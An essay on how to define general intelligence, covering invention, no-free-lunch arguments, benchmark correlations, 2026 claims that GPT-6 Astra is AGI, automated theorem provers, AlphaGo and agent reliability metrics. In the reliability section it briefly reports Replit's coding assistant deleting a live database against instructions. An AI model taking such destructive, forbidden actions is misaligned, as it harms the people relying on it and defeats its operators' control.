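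Defenders of the invention account can reply that when a person handles an unfamiliar situation, the response is already new to that person. Turing's example was a traffic light that shows red and green together because of a fault. No rule covers this, so a driver has to decide what to do. Stopping seems safest, but the lorry behind may not stop, and no list of further rules would anticipate every difficulty. The nurse meets such cases too, as when two doctors have each prescribed something sensible and the combination is making the patient confused. Even conversation counts, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people produce new and suitable sentences almost every time they talk. Deutsch goes further and treats learning itself as creative, because a pupil cannot copy an idea directly from a teacher's head and has to guess what the teacher means, then correct the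 guess.

This reply lets the nurse and the driver count as producing something new, but the payroll program then counts too, since every payslip is new to it. The faulty traffic light is different because the driver's usual method no longer gives an answer, so he has to find another. That is close to Chollet's idea of generalization difficulty, the part of a solution that practice did not supply. Much of the disagreement between the two accounts disappears if "new" means new to the person. It returns only if "new" means new to the world, a standard that hardly anyone meets.

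Deutsch defines intelligence by what a system can do, not by how often it does it. By that standard, the nurse counts as intelligent because she can work out an explanation when she needs one, even if she goes a month without needing one. She would get little credit for that month under the proposed definition, which is based on the outcomes a system produces, if every outcome had to be new. The definition works better if it requires new outcomes only where familiar methods fail. To find out whether a nurse or a machine meets that requirement, an employer has to find a case that the training did not cover, because watching a quiet shift will reveal little.

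## The view that general intelligence is not one thing

The accounts described so far differ on what general intelligence is, but they all depend on the term describing something. Some researchers deny that it does. They think people and machines each have a collection of abilities, and that calling one collection "general" only records which abilities people value. If they are right, the words "many domains" in the proposed definition are a problem, because nobody can choose without bias which domains to count.

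### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that human intelligence is itself specialised. They say evolution tuned people for the tasks their ancestors needed to survive, such as walking, seeing and planning. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever. He is very good compared with other people, but a computer program that is not especially hard to write can beat him easily. They conclude that humans in general are bad at chess and fail to notice because they compare themselves only with each other.

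Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is a good reply to the claim that people could learn everything, but most people who call humans general mean only that humans have a wide range of abilities. Someone who plays chess badly, cooks fairly well and learned Portuguese at forty has such a range, even if some machine beats her at each of these things.

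Goldfeder and colleagues also list seven definitions of AGI and reject them all. They reject definitions based on human abilities because those abilities are not truly general, and Legg and Hutter's because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. The second objection is mistaken because Legg and Hutter proposed a scale, on which a system can score low. The list includes the sentence from OpenAI's charter twice, once credited to a different paper, and they reject it for a different reason each time.

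They would replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A system has it if it can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast the system learns. They expect specialised systems to do best. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins very accurately, and they see no reason for the same system to fold laundry as well.

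The proposal keeps more of the old idea of AGI than its name suggests. A system that could learn to beat people at every human task would be about as general as anyone has required an AGI to be, even if it began with few skills. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that their definition is close to Chollet's, though they object to his word "general" and to his use of people as the standard of comparison. They leave "useful" undefined, so somebody still has to decide which tasks matter.

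### No free lunch

The claim that true generality is impossible relies on the "no free lunch" theorems. The best-known version, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, is about searching for the best solution to a problem. A related result about learning from examples is easier to illustrate.

Suppose there are four light bulbs, each on or off, giving 16 possible arrangements. A learner sees three of the bulbs and guesses the fourth. One learner guesses that the fourth matches the majority of the first three, and another always guesses the opposite. If the first three are all on, only two arrangements are possible, one with the fourth bulb on and one with it off, so each learner is right in one of them. The same is true for every other combination of the first three. Over all 16 arrangements, each learner is right in eight, and no other rule can do better.

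Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes that generality exists only relative to a distribution of tasks, meaning a set of tasks and how often each comes up. "This system is an AGI" therefore has no meaning until the speaker also specifies the tasks, their distribution, the scoring and the available resources. One of Majumdar's conditions for AGI is breadth:

P( Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ ) ≥ 1 − δ

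Here τ is a task drawn at random from the chosen distribution, and Π is agent A's score on that task with resources B. The agent has to reach the pass mark θ with probability at least 1 − δ, so δ is the highest failure rate the definition allows.

Majumdar proves that the verdict depends on the distribution by considering one task that an agent does well and one that it does badly. The agent passes if the distribution contains only the first task and fails if it contains only the second. This is correct, but a distribution with a single task is the opposite of what people mean by "general". Majumdar also says that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can turn a pass into a fail. The proof does not show this, because it needs a change larger than δ. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and the agent currently never fails, turning its pass into a fail requires replacing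 more than 5% of the tasks with ones it cannot do.

Another of Majumdar's theorems is that no program can always decide correctly, from an agent's code, whether the agent is an AGI. But the same is true of almost every question about how programs behave, and engineers manage by running programs and seeing what they do.

The no-free-lunch result also has little bearing on the world we live in, because it gives every possible arrangement equal weight. In a world picked at random from these arrangements, the past would be no guide to the future, and bread that had always fed people would be as likely as not to poison them tomorrow. Nearly all such worlds are noise, and describing one would take almost as long as listing everything that happens in it. In our world, objects persist and similar things usually behave in similar ways, whether someone is cooking, sailing or doing chemistry. A learner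 that expects such regularities can do better than others in all three domains without contradicting any theorem.

The result does prove that every successful learner depends on some assumption about the world. Legg and Hutter made theirs explicit by giving simple environments more weight.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost nothing. This assumes that each task needs its own share, but a child learning to read does not have to divide her effort among all the books she will ever open. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure and hurt when they conflict, so the case for specialists depends on which is more common. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra can lay out a circuit board, animate a car's transmission and draft a tax return,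 according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Those tasks evidently have enough in common for one model to attempt them all, though laundry may have too little in common with them.

### Falcons, whales and submarines

People have also mastered domains for which evolution did not prepare them. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface, but either would die in the other's environment. People have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in machines they designed, though their distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation as something animals can do and people cannot, but engineers have built sonar.

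A critic could answer that some of this generality belongs to societies rather than single brains, because building a submarine takes thousands of people who rely on the work of earlier generations. That is a fair point, but whales also live in groups and learn from one another, and they have not built aircraft.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest an explanation that compares two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual trips, but Beth can find an address she has never visited, avoid rush-hour traffic and perhaps help plan the streets of another town. Some kinds of learning apply to far more problems than others, so one person's intelligence can be more general than another's even if neither can do everything.

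### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept that some systems are more general than others. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and generality as the range of goals and environments in which a system can do so. But they reject a single scale of intelligence. If one person divided all thinking into types of task, weighted them and calculated that a system had an intelligence of 3.56, another could divide and weight the tasks differently, just as reasonably, and get a very different number.

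They call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence". A strange system is superhuman at some things and worse than most people at others, sometimes within the same domain. Strangeness depends on who is judging, so an octopus might not share our sense that octopuses are stranger than dogs.

This view affects how to interpret mistakes. An image classifier may label a strawberry as a toy poodle after changes to the picture that no person would notice. A person who made that mistake would probably have something badly wrong with them, so critics infer that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that the inference works only for minds like ours. They cite experiments in which classifiers responded consistently to features that were really in the images but invisible to people. People fall for optical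 illusions too, and would look just as foolish to a creature immune to them. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score is little evidence of a machine's other abilities, because the test was designed for humans, in whom skill at those puzzles goes along with other abilities.

If they are right, the proposed definition should not count a failure as incompetent just because no human would fail that way. A hospital might still prefer human errors, since its staff have years of practice catching them.

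Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that their case against a single scale depends on different abilities being only weakly correlated. The weaker the correlations, the more information a single number loses. If everyone good at one thing were equally good at everything else, one number would be enough. They believe the correlations are weak, citing the psychologist Howard Gardner, but researchers have measured them.

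### Do abilities go together?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman reported this pattern, which underlies the *g* factor, in 1904, and Krakauer notes that later researchers found it across many populations. When researchers build separate sets of tests and extract the common factor from each, the factors correlate at more than 0.95. The common factor also predicts how people do at school and at work. It typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in scores, so a single number leaves out a lot, but much less than Gardner's view implies.

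The correlations between test scores need not come from a single ability. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that they could arise because different tests draw on some of the same abilities. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, all equally important, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 abilities, so people's scores on them will correlate at about 0.5. In a set of ten such tests, one factor will explain about 55% of the variation. That is within the range found in real human test scores, even though the example includes no general ability.

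AI models show an even stronger pattern. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard's scores on twelve benchmarks from 6 July 2026. The leaderboard covered 421 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting, and the main results come from the 96 with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average, and one factor explained 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks had in common. Other researchers have found similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% of all variation for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%.

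Part of this pattern comes from general progress over time. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, though the sample was too small to estimate the drop precisely. A similar adjustment lowered the share in Krakauer's sample of models from 90% to 77%.

A single number also loses some information. Zhu left out each of the four benchmarks that imitate paid work in turn and predicted its scores from the other benchmarks. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and a description with three factors explained 81%. The gain is small but appears to be real, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best.

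These figures come from systems with similar designs, trained on much of the same text by companies trying to improve on many benchmarks at once. Adding a chess program and a payroll program to the sample would weaken the correlations. The figures also compare the models with one another, not with people. If every model scored exactly 40 points higher on algebra than on reading clocks, the correlation between the two would be perfect, yet every model would look very unlike a human. The correlations are therefore good evidence that one number can roughly rank today's language models, but not that it can place a model on a scale with people, which is the comparison Chilson and Schwitzgebel mainly doubt.

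A definition can also do without a single underlying ability. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose keeping generality, defined as average performance over a wide range of tasks, without assuming that a hidden property called intelligence explains it. They add a measure of how a system's successes are spread over easy and hard tasks. If two systems each solve half the tasks, but one solves the easier half and the other a random half, the first counts as more general because its failures are more predictable. However, a system that could do only the very easiest tasks would also count as extremely general, so their formula needs a separate measure of how much the system can do.

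The proposed definition is also about outcomes, not what produces them. It could therefore still hold if general intelligence turned out to be many abilities working together, though someone would have to choose the domains.

### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide, and he ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", Axios reported. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote without hedging that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had made the chips used to train Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia's financial interest is a reason to treat Huang's claim with caution, but it doesn't show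 that the claim is false.

Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*), and if he was right, AGI did not arrive with Astra. According to TechSpot, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw then.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus preferred a list of ten very different tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. They had agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes a passage Marcus wrote around the time of Astra's release, in which he said that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them.

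On 10 September the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, noting that none of them is generally accepted. The verdict depends heavily on the test:

| Standard | What it requires | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Converse like a person | The AGI Society points to results from earlier GPT models | Probably passes |
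| Learning unfamiliar games | Learn as efficiently as people do | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels | Passes, though ARC Prize does not call this AGI |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do the jobs that people are paid to do | OpenAI reports 41.4% on AutomationBench, a work-related benchmark | Not shown to pass |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen | Astra is software and has no body | Cannot try without a robot |
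| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Succeed at eight out of ten | Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at one | Fails |

Experts who commented on the claims also applied different standards. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that Astra could not do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect failures of that kind even from a highly intelligent machine. Marcus had also helped write the ten-ability definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, for which Astra has no official score. Forrester complains that several tasks in his bet with Brundage seem to require superintelligence, not AGI.

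It is also unclear whether general intelligence should be attributed to one system or to several working together. Within days of these statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger, unreleased model generated the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several have done. Goldfeder and colleagues want teams of specialised systems, so by their standard the team might be the right thing to judge.

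Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI to a vague destination whose exact location people dispute only as they get near it. Someone driving from Edinburgh to London does not need to know where London begins. When the car reaches the outer suburbs, one passenger may say they have arrived while another insists on Trafalgar Square, but London still exists and they have clearly left Scotland. Likewise, Chilson and Schwitzgebel think there is no definite point at which a machine becomes generally intelligent, but they accept that chess machines are narrower than people on almost any plausible measure. The passengers can settle their dispute only by saying why they are going to London. Similarly, a company that wants Astra to run its payroll needs to know how well it handles payroll and the surprises that come with it, not whether AGI has arrived.

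## Whether ordinary software differs in kind from intelligence

Many companies use ordinary software for payroll, and hardly anyone calls that software intelligent. The usual explanation is that traditional computing is fast and repeatable but invents nothing. The best argument for this claim is that a programmer supplies the method. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist Autor (2014) writes that before a computer can do a task, a programmer must fully understand the steps and then write a program that makes the machine simulate them. A computer that processes a payroll or alphabetizes names does almost exactly what clerks used to do by hand. The great change has been in cost, and Autor cites an estimate that the real cost of a standard set of calculations has fallen by a factor of at least 1.7 trillion since people did them manually.

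Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, trace this arrangement back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns according to instructions on punched cards. One set of more than 10,000 cards produced a silk portrait of Jacquard. The loom could weave the portrait repeatedly, but a person first had to turn the picture into cards. Lovelace made much the same point about the Analytical Engine.

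### Why programmers could automate some work and not other work

Autor and colleagues call a task *routine* if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is routine, but most people would find it harder than organising a wardrobe, which is not routine. The explanation comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A driver can see that a pedestrian is about to step into the road, but she would struggle to list the signs she relied on, and a programmer needs that list to write the rules. In 2003 Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque as examples of nonroutine work.

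They tested this idea by combining official American descriptions of what each occupation involves with data on who held which jobs from 1960 to 1998. If computers replace people mainly in routine tasks, falling computer prices should have led people to do less routine work and more problem-solving and complex communication. This happened from the 1970s onwards, mostly in the industries that were adopting computers fastest, after only small changes in the 1960s. The shift also appeared among workers at every level of education, so a better-educated workforce cannot be the main explanation.

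This is good evidence about what employers used computers for, but weaker evidence about what an ordinary program can do, because few employers wanted a program that searched for mathematical proofs. A task can also become routine without changing, if somebody works out the rules. Engineers eventually got around Polanyi's problem by having machines infer the rules from examples. When Autor described this approach in 2014, he thought the remaining difficulties were immense, but driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic.

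A programmer can understand every step a machine takes and still not know the answer it will reach, even when the machine does not learn from examples. Suppose a programmer wants to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, but has never seen a solution. The programmer can tell the machine to add queens one at a time, check for attacks, and take back the last queen whenever it gets stuck. The programmer has supplied ways to search and to recognise success, and learns the arrangement from the machine. Autor's description fits the search procedure, but that does not mean the programmer already had the solution.

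### A proof, a better proof, an antenna and a move

Before their General Problem Solver, Newell, Shaw and Simon built the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Histories usually date the program to 1956, but Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, points out that it was not yet running on a machine at that summer's Dartmouth workshop. Its designers had tested parts of it by having relatives and students act as its components. In machine runs during 1957, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the relevant chapter.

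The designers gave the program *Principia*'s axioms, a few rules for deriving one formula from another, and search strategies based on how people solve problems. One of the theorems it proved is that if P implies its own falsehood, then P is false. The program started from the axiom "if A or A, then A" and substituted "not P" for A, which gave "if not P or not P, then not P". *Principia* defines "P implies Q" as "not P, or Q", so the program finished the proof by rewriting "not P or not P" as "P implies not P". Shrager got a 1963 version of the code running again, and it found this proof well within its limit on effort. It proved 16 of the 23 theorems he gave it, and it could use each theorem it proved as a step in later proofs.

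The original Logic Theorist improved on the proof of Theorem 2.85 in *Principia Mathematica*, which states that if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p is true or q implies r. Whitehead and Russell needed six rather obscure steps and three earlier theorems to prove it, according to Pratt (2011) in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*. The program found a simpler proof in under five minutes, according to a letter from Simon to Russell reproduced on the Portal Site for Russellian in Japan. Russell replied that he was delighted by this example of "the superiority of your machine to Whitehead and me".

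The proof was a small invention. Pratt notes that anyone can see why the theorem is true: if p is true, the conclusion holds at once, and if p is false, the premise reduces to "q implies r". The program had only found a better proof of it from Whitehead and Russell's axioms. Still, neither its designers nor Whitehead and Russell had given it that proof.

The EQP program, which William McCune developed at Argonne National Laboratory, found something that mathematicians had wanted for decades. In 1933 E. V. Huntington published three equations that define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Shortly afterwards Herbert Robbins conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third:

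n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

This equation holds in Boolean algebra, where + means "or" and n means "not". If x is false, then y is either true or false, so exactly one of "not (x or y)" and "not (x or not y)" is true. If x is true, neither is. Joining the two with "or" therefore gives "not x", and the outer n turns that back into x. The hard question was whether every system that obeys this equation, and in which the order and grouping of sums make no difference, is a Boolean algebra. Robbins and Huntington could not prove that it is, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on the problem.

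McCune (1996) explains in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* that S. Winker had already proved by hand that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it contains some C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). McCune gave EQP the Robbins equation and the assumption that no such pair exists, and the program derived consequences for about eight days until it reached a contradiction on 10 October 1996. McCune then had a second program reconstruct the proof in detail and a third, simple enough for people to inspect, check every step.

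EQP also relied on human ideas for narrowing its search. It repeatedly had to match one expression with another, and the number of possible matches can be enormous when the order of terms doesn't matter. Hurd (2004), in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, gives an example with 1,044,569 possible matches, which one of EQP's shortcuts cut to 139. In theory, the shortcut could have discarded a match that the proof needed. People supplied the conjecture, Winker's part of the argument and a heavily restricted search, but the program found the rest of the argument, which nobody had found before.

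NASA's engineers used a different kind of search, called an evolutionary algorithm, to design an antenna for three small satellites. This kind of algorithm scores a collection of designs, then varies and combines the better ones to make new designs. People choose how to describe a design to the computer and write the scoring rule, called a fitness function. The engineers used two such algorithms and built the best antenna from each. The mission's requirements changed while they were testing the antennas for flight. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, they made small changes to the algorithms, mostly to the scoring rules, and had two new antennas designed, built and tested within a month. One of the new designs went into space in March 2006.

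Unlike a payroll programmer after a change in the law, the NASA engineers did not have to work out the new design themselves. They revised the stated requirements, and the search found a design that met them. That is a considerable difference, although antennas are unusually suitable for automatic scoring because engineers can calculate their properties.

AlphaGo played move 37, which Bringsjord refused to count as original, in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The program had learned first from games between human experts and then by playing against versions of itself. One of its neural networks suggested likely moves and another estimated who would win. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance. The professional player Fan Hui explains on Google Arts & Culture that this was AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would play it.

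Move 37 counts as inventive because it was unlikely and helped win the game. Low probability alone isn't enough, since the board had more than 300 empty points and many moves were presumably just as unlikely because they were terrible. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but he said the move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Two games later he played a move with the same 1 in 10,000 estimate and won. Anyone who calls his move inventive but AlphaGo's mere calculation needs a reason other than how unusual or effective the moves were.

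It is also hard to credit the human experts with move 37, since they had taught that such moves were bad. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, adds that a later program, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and still found new strategies in Go and chess. But AlphaGo could only play Go. A machine can therefore invent without having general intelligence, so a definition that requires invention must also require breadth.

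Hassabis says that true original invention would take more, such as creating a game as deep and elegant as Go. In every one of these cases, people could specify exactly what counted as success, whether a valid proof, a good radio signal or a win. Nobody can write a scoring rule for an elegant game, though experienced players often recognise one. Polanyi's point therefore applies to goals as well as methods, and a conventional search program is of little use where people cannot specify what they are looking for.

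### Repeatability and invention

The contrast between ordinary software and intelligence treats repeatability as a sign that a program cannot invent. These are separate properties, and systems exist with every combination of them:

| | Finds useful new results | Finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Same output from the same input | EQP | Pocket calculator |
| Output can vary between runs | AlphaGo | Random text generator |

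A theorem prover such as EQP can be *deterministic*, meaning that it takes the same steps every time it runs with the same input and settings. Its proof is still a discovery. On a second run the proof is no longer new to the world, but the program keeps no memory of the first run and has to find the proof again.

AlphaGo is different because its search includes some chance. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable? (2017)* argues that a second copy, trained the same way, might never have learned the value of such a move, because it might not have tried anything similar while playing against itself. Even the copy that played Lee randomly chose some of the moves it examined, so it might have missed move 37 on another day. Human inventions often depend on chance too. A chemist who has a good idea after a chance conversation might not have had it if she had missed her train.

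Randomness can help a search by making it try things it would otherwise pass over, but it isn't the source of the invention. Computers usually produce "random" numbers from a formula with a starting value, called a seed. If an engineer runs an evolutionary algorithm for designing antennas twice with the same seed, on a machine that does everything in the same order, both runs will produce the same antenna. Fixing the seed doesn't make the antenna any worse or less new. A random text generator with a fixed seed also repeats its output, but that output is useless.

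People who want an inventive system to be dependable usually want a good answer to each new problem, which is what a company hopes to get from its research department. Producing the same output from the same input, as a payroll program does, is valuable only when the same problem recurs.

### What chess turned out to require

People often stop saying that a task needs intelligence once a machine can do it, which is called the *AI effect*. John McCarthy complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". But according to Wikipedia's *AI effect*, he did not think Deep Blue was a good example, because he saw it as a brute-force machine with no deep understanding of chess.

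In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program made only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalls thinking this far-fetched even at the time. In February 1996 Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, though it lost the match. "I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter said in a New York Times story that also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He now thought a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings.

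This looks more like learning than moving the goalposts. Hofstadter had said in advance what he thought chess required, and Deep Blue's win showed he was wrong. *Reframing the "AI Effect"* makes the same point more generally. People assumed a machine would need all the abilities a human player uses, and then a machine without most of them won. On this view, we learn something about the task from such a success, but perhaps nothing about how close anyone is to general intelligence.

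McDermott used Hofstadter's comparison to argue the opposite, that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly. He was answering commentators who dismissed the machine because it searched millions of positions "blindly". He argued that any explanation of intelligence must break it into smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent, because otherwise it leaves the intelligence unexplained. A grandmaster might unconsciously compare each position with 10,000 she has studied and experience the result as insight. If a computer did the same thing, everyone could see it working through the list.

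Critics who say a program can't be intelligent because we know how it works are changing the standard after it has been met, since any success would fail their test once somebody explained it. Narrowness is a much better objection. McDermott thought Deep Blue deserved little credit because it couldn't recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won, and he called it "a little bit" intelligent.

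Simon also thought the difference was one of degree. Deep Blue searched very fast and discarded useless lines of play, and he was willing to call that combination thinking. He had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he admitted he had expected selective search to matter more and brute force less. The philosopher John Searle thought the difference was one of kind, and that Deep Blue was no more a thinker than a pocket calculator, because human intelligence requires consciousness. Searle was not raising his standard to exclude Deep Blue either, since no chess result could have met it. But the proposed definition covers only what a system produces, not what it is like to be that system.

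The incentives have since changed. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after each advance, whereas the leading AI companies are now trying to remove it. A company can lower a standard after seeing its product's results just as easily as a critic can raise one. A prediction like Hofstadter's helps in either case, because it was clear enough to be proved wrong and he published it seventeen years before Deep Blue's first win over Kasparov.

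### When a machine writes the program

The case for a difference in kind depends on the programmer having found the method, but the programmer may now be a machine. Hassabis describes AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that searches for more efficient algorithms. It found a new way to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers used in most neural network calculations. That method is a fixed sequence of operations that any computer can carry out without AlphaEvolve.

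Suppose a language model reads the overtime law and a company's contracts and writes a payroll program, which the company tests and then runs unchanged for five years. The program is narrow automation, just as it would be if an employee had written the same code, and nobody could tell from its monthly work whether a person or a machine wrote it.

Someone who believes in a difference of kind can argue that finding a method and carrying one out are different activities. A payroll program that ran a trillion times faster would still pay last year's overtime rate after the law changed. It stores the rate but not the reason for it, so it cannot detect that the rate is out of date. Unchanged code can even become dangerous when the systems around it change, as the trading firm Knight Capital found in 2012. A language model can read the new law and write a different program, which the old program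 could not do at any speed.

The language model is a program too. When it writes the payroll code, a computer multiplies and adds numbers according to fixed instructions. If following instructions ruled out invention, the model could not invent anything either. Many programs also fall between payroll software and the language model. A navigation program can find a route that no programmer ever considered, but few people would call that an invention. EQP searched for a chain of equations instead of a chain of streets, and mathematicians had looked for that chain without success. It is hard to say where between these two programs search becomes invention, because that depends on how much people have already worked out and how difficult the rest is.

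The argument for a difference in kind correctly distinguishes carrying out a method from inventing one, but this doesn't divide machines into two groups, because one computer can do both and some programs do a little of each. Most commercial software carries out methods that people found, but "traditional computing invents nothing" is false as a general rule, since the Logic Theorist was a counterexample by 1957. The theorem prover EQP differs from general intelligence mainly because it could do little else and people had done much of the work before it started.

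The company might still prefer its fixed payroll program to having a language model calculate every payslip afresh. The program is cheap to run and somebody has checked it, whereas the model's answers can vary from one run to the next.

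## Whether intelligence has to be reliable

The proposed definition makes reliability part of intelligence. Suppose a company won't let a language model calculate its payslips because the answers can vary from one run to the next. If the definition is right, that variation is a gap in the model's intelligence, not just an inconvenience.

The case that intelligence has to be reliable comes from how people judge competence. Suppose a pharmacist reads prescriptions correctly on most days, but neither she nor anyone else can tell in advance which days those will be. Few customers would call her good at reading prescriptions, because they couldn't depend on her and her correct readings would look to them much like luck.

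The rival view is that intelligence is the best a person or machine can do, and that dependability is a separate engineering matter. Gignac and Szodorai, for example, define intelligence as maximal capacity. A chess grandmaster with a fever may play badly without being any less intelligent. GPT-6 Astra's lower score on the ARC-AGI-3 games in the standard harness also fits this view, since it was partly due to poor note-keeping rather than an inability to work out the games.

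### Four kinds of reliability

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear reactors have long measured dependability separately from average performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to AI agents, dividing reliability into four dimensions and measuring them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a failure | How they tested it |
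|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | It approves a refund on three of five identical requests | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | It understands "Friday morning" but not "Friday AM" | Reworded instructions, reformatted data and simulated tool failures |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to be wrong? | It is right 55% of the time when it claims 90% confidence | Asking it to rate its confidence after each task |
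| Safety | How bad are its failures? | It deletes shared documents, where another agent would only misname a folder | A language model looked for broken rules and judged their severity |

Predictability involves two separate skills. An agent is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its results, so that it is right on 80% of the tasks for which it claims 80% confidence. It has good *discrimination* if it is more confident about the tasks it gets right than about those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds on 70 tasks out of 100 and claims 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. If a manager wants people to redo the 30 most doubtful results, the agent's confidence doesn't help identify them. Choosing 30 at random would leave about 21 wrong results among the other 70, whereas perfect discrimination would leave none.

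The Brier score measures both skills. Rabanser and colleagues count success as 1 and failure as 0, average the squared differences between confidence and outcome, and subtract the average from 1. The agent that always claims 70% confidence scores 0.79. An agent with the same success rate that claims 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong scores 0.97.

To score safety, they multiply the chance of breaking a rule by the average severity of the breach and subtract the result from 1. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the rest of the time would still score 0.99, so they leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions. Their examples of real failures include Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

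### Consistency without competence

The formula for outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p_t − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of runs on which the agent succeeds at task t. An agent that succeeds at a task on 70% of runs scores (1.4 − 1)² = 0.16. One that succeeds half the time scores 0, the lowest possible. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does an agent that always fails. A broken refund program that rejects every valid request would therefore be perfectly consistent. Reliability means little without competence, so the proposed definition needs both.

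The formula gives consistent failure a high score for a practical reason. Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of their runs over a set of ten tasks. The first always solves the same six tasks and never the other four, so its consistency is 1. The second succeeds 60% of the time on every task, so its consistency is 0.04. A manager can give the first agent its six tasks and find someone else for the rest, but can't divide the work this way with the second.

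Five runs is a small sample for measuring this. An agent with a true success rate of 70% would score about 0.33 on average over five runs, rather than 0.16, because chance streaks of success or failure look like consistency.

### Small gains over 24 months

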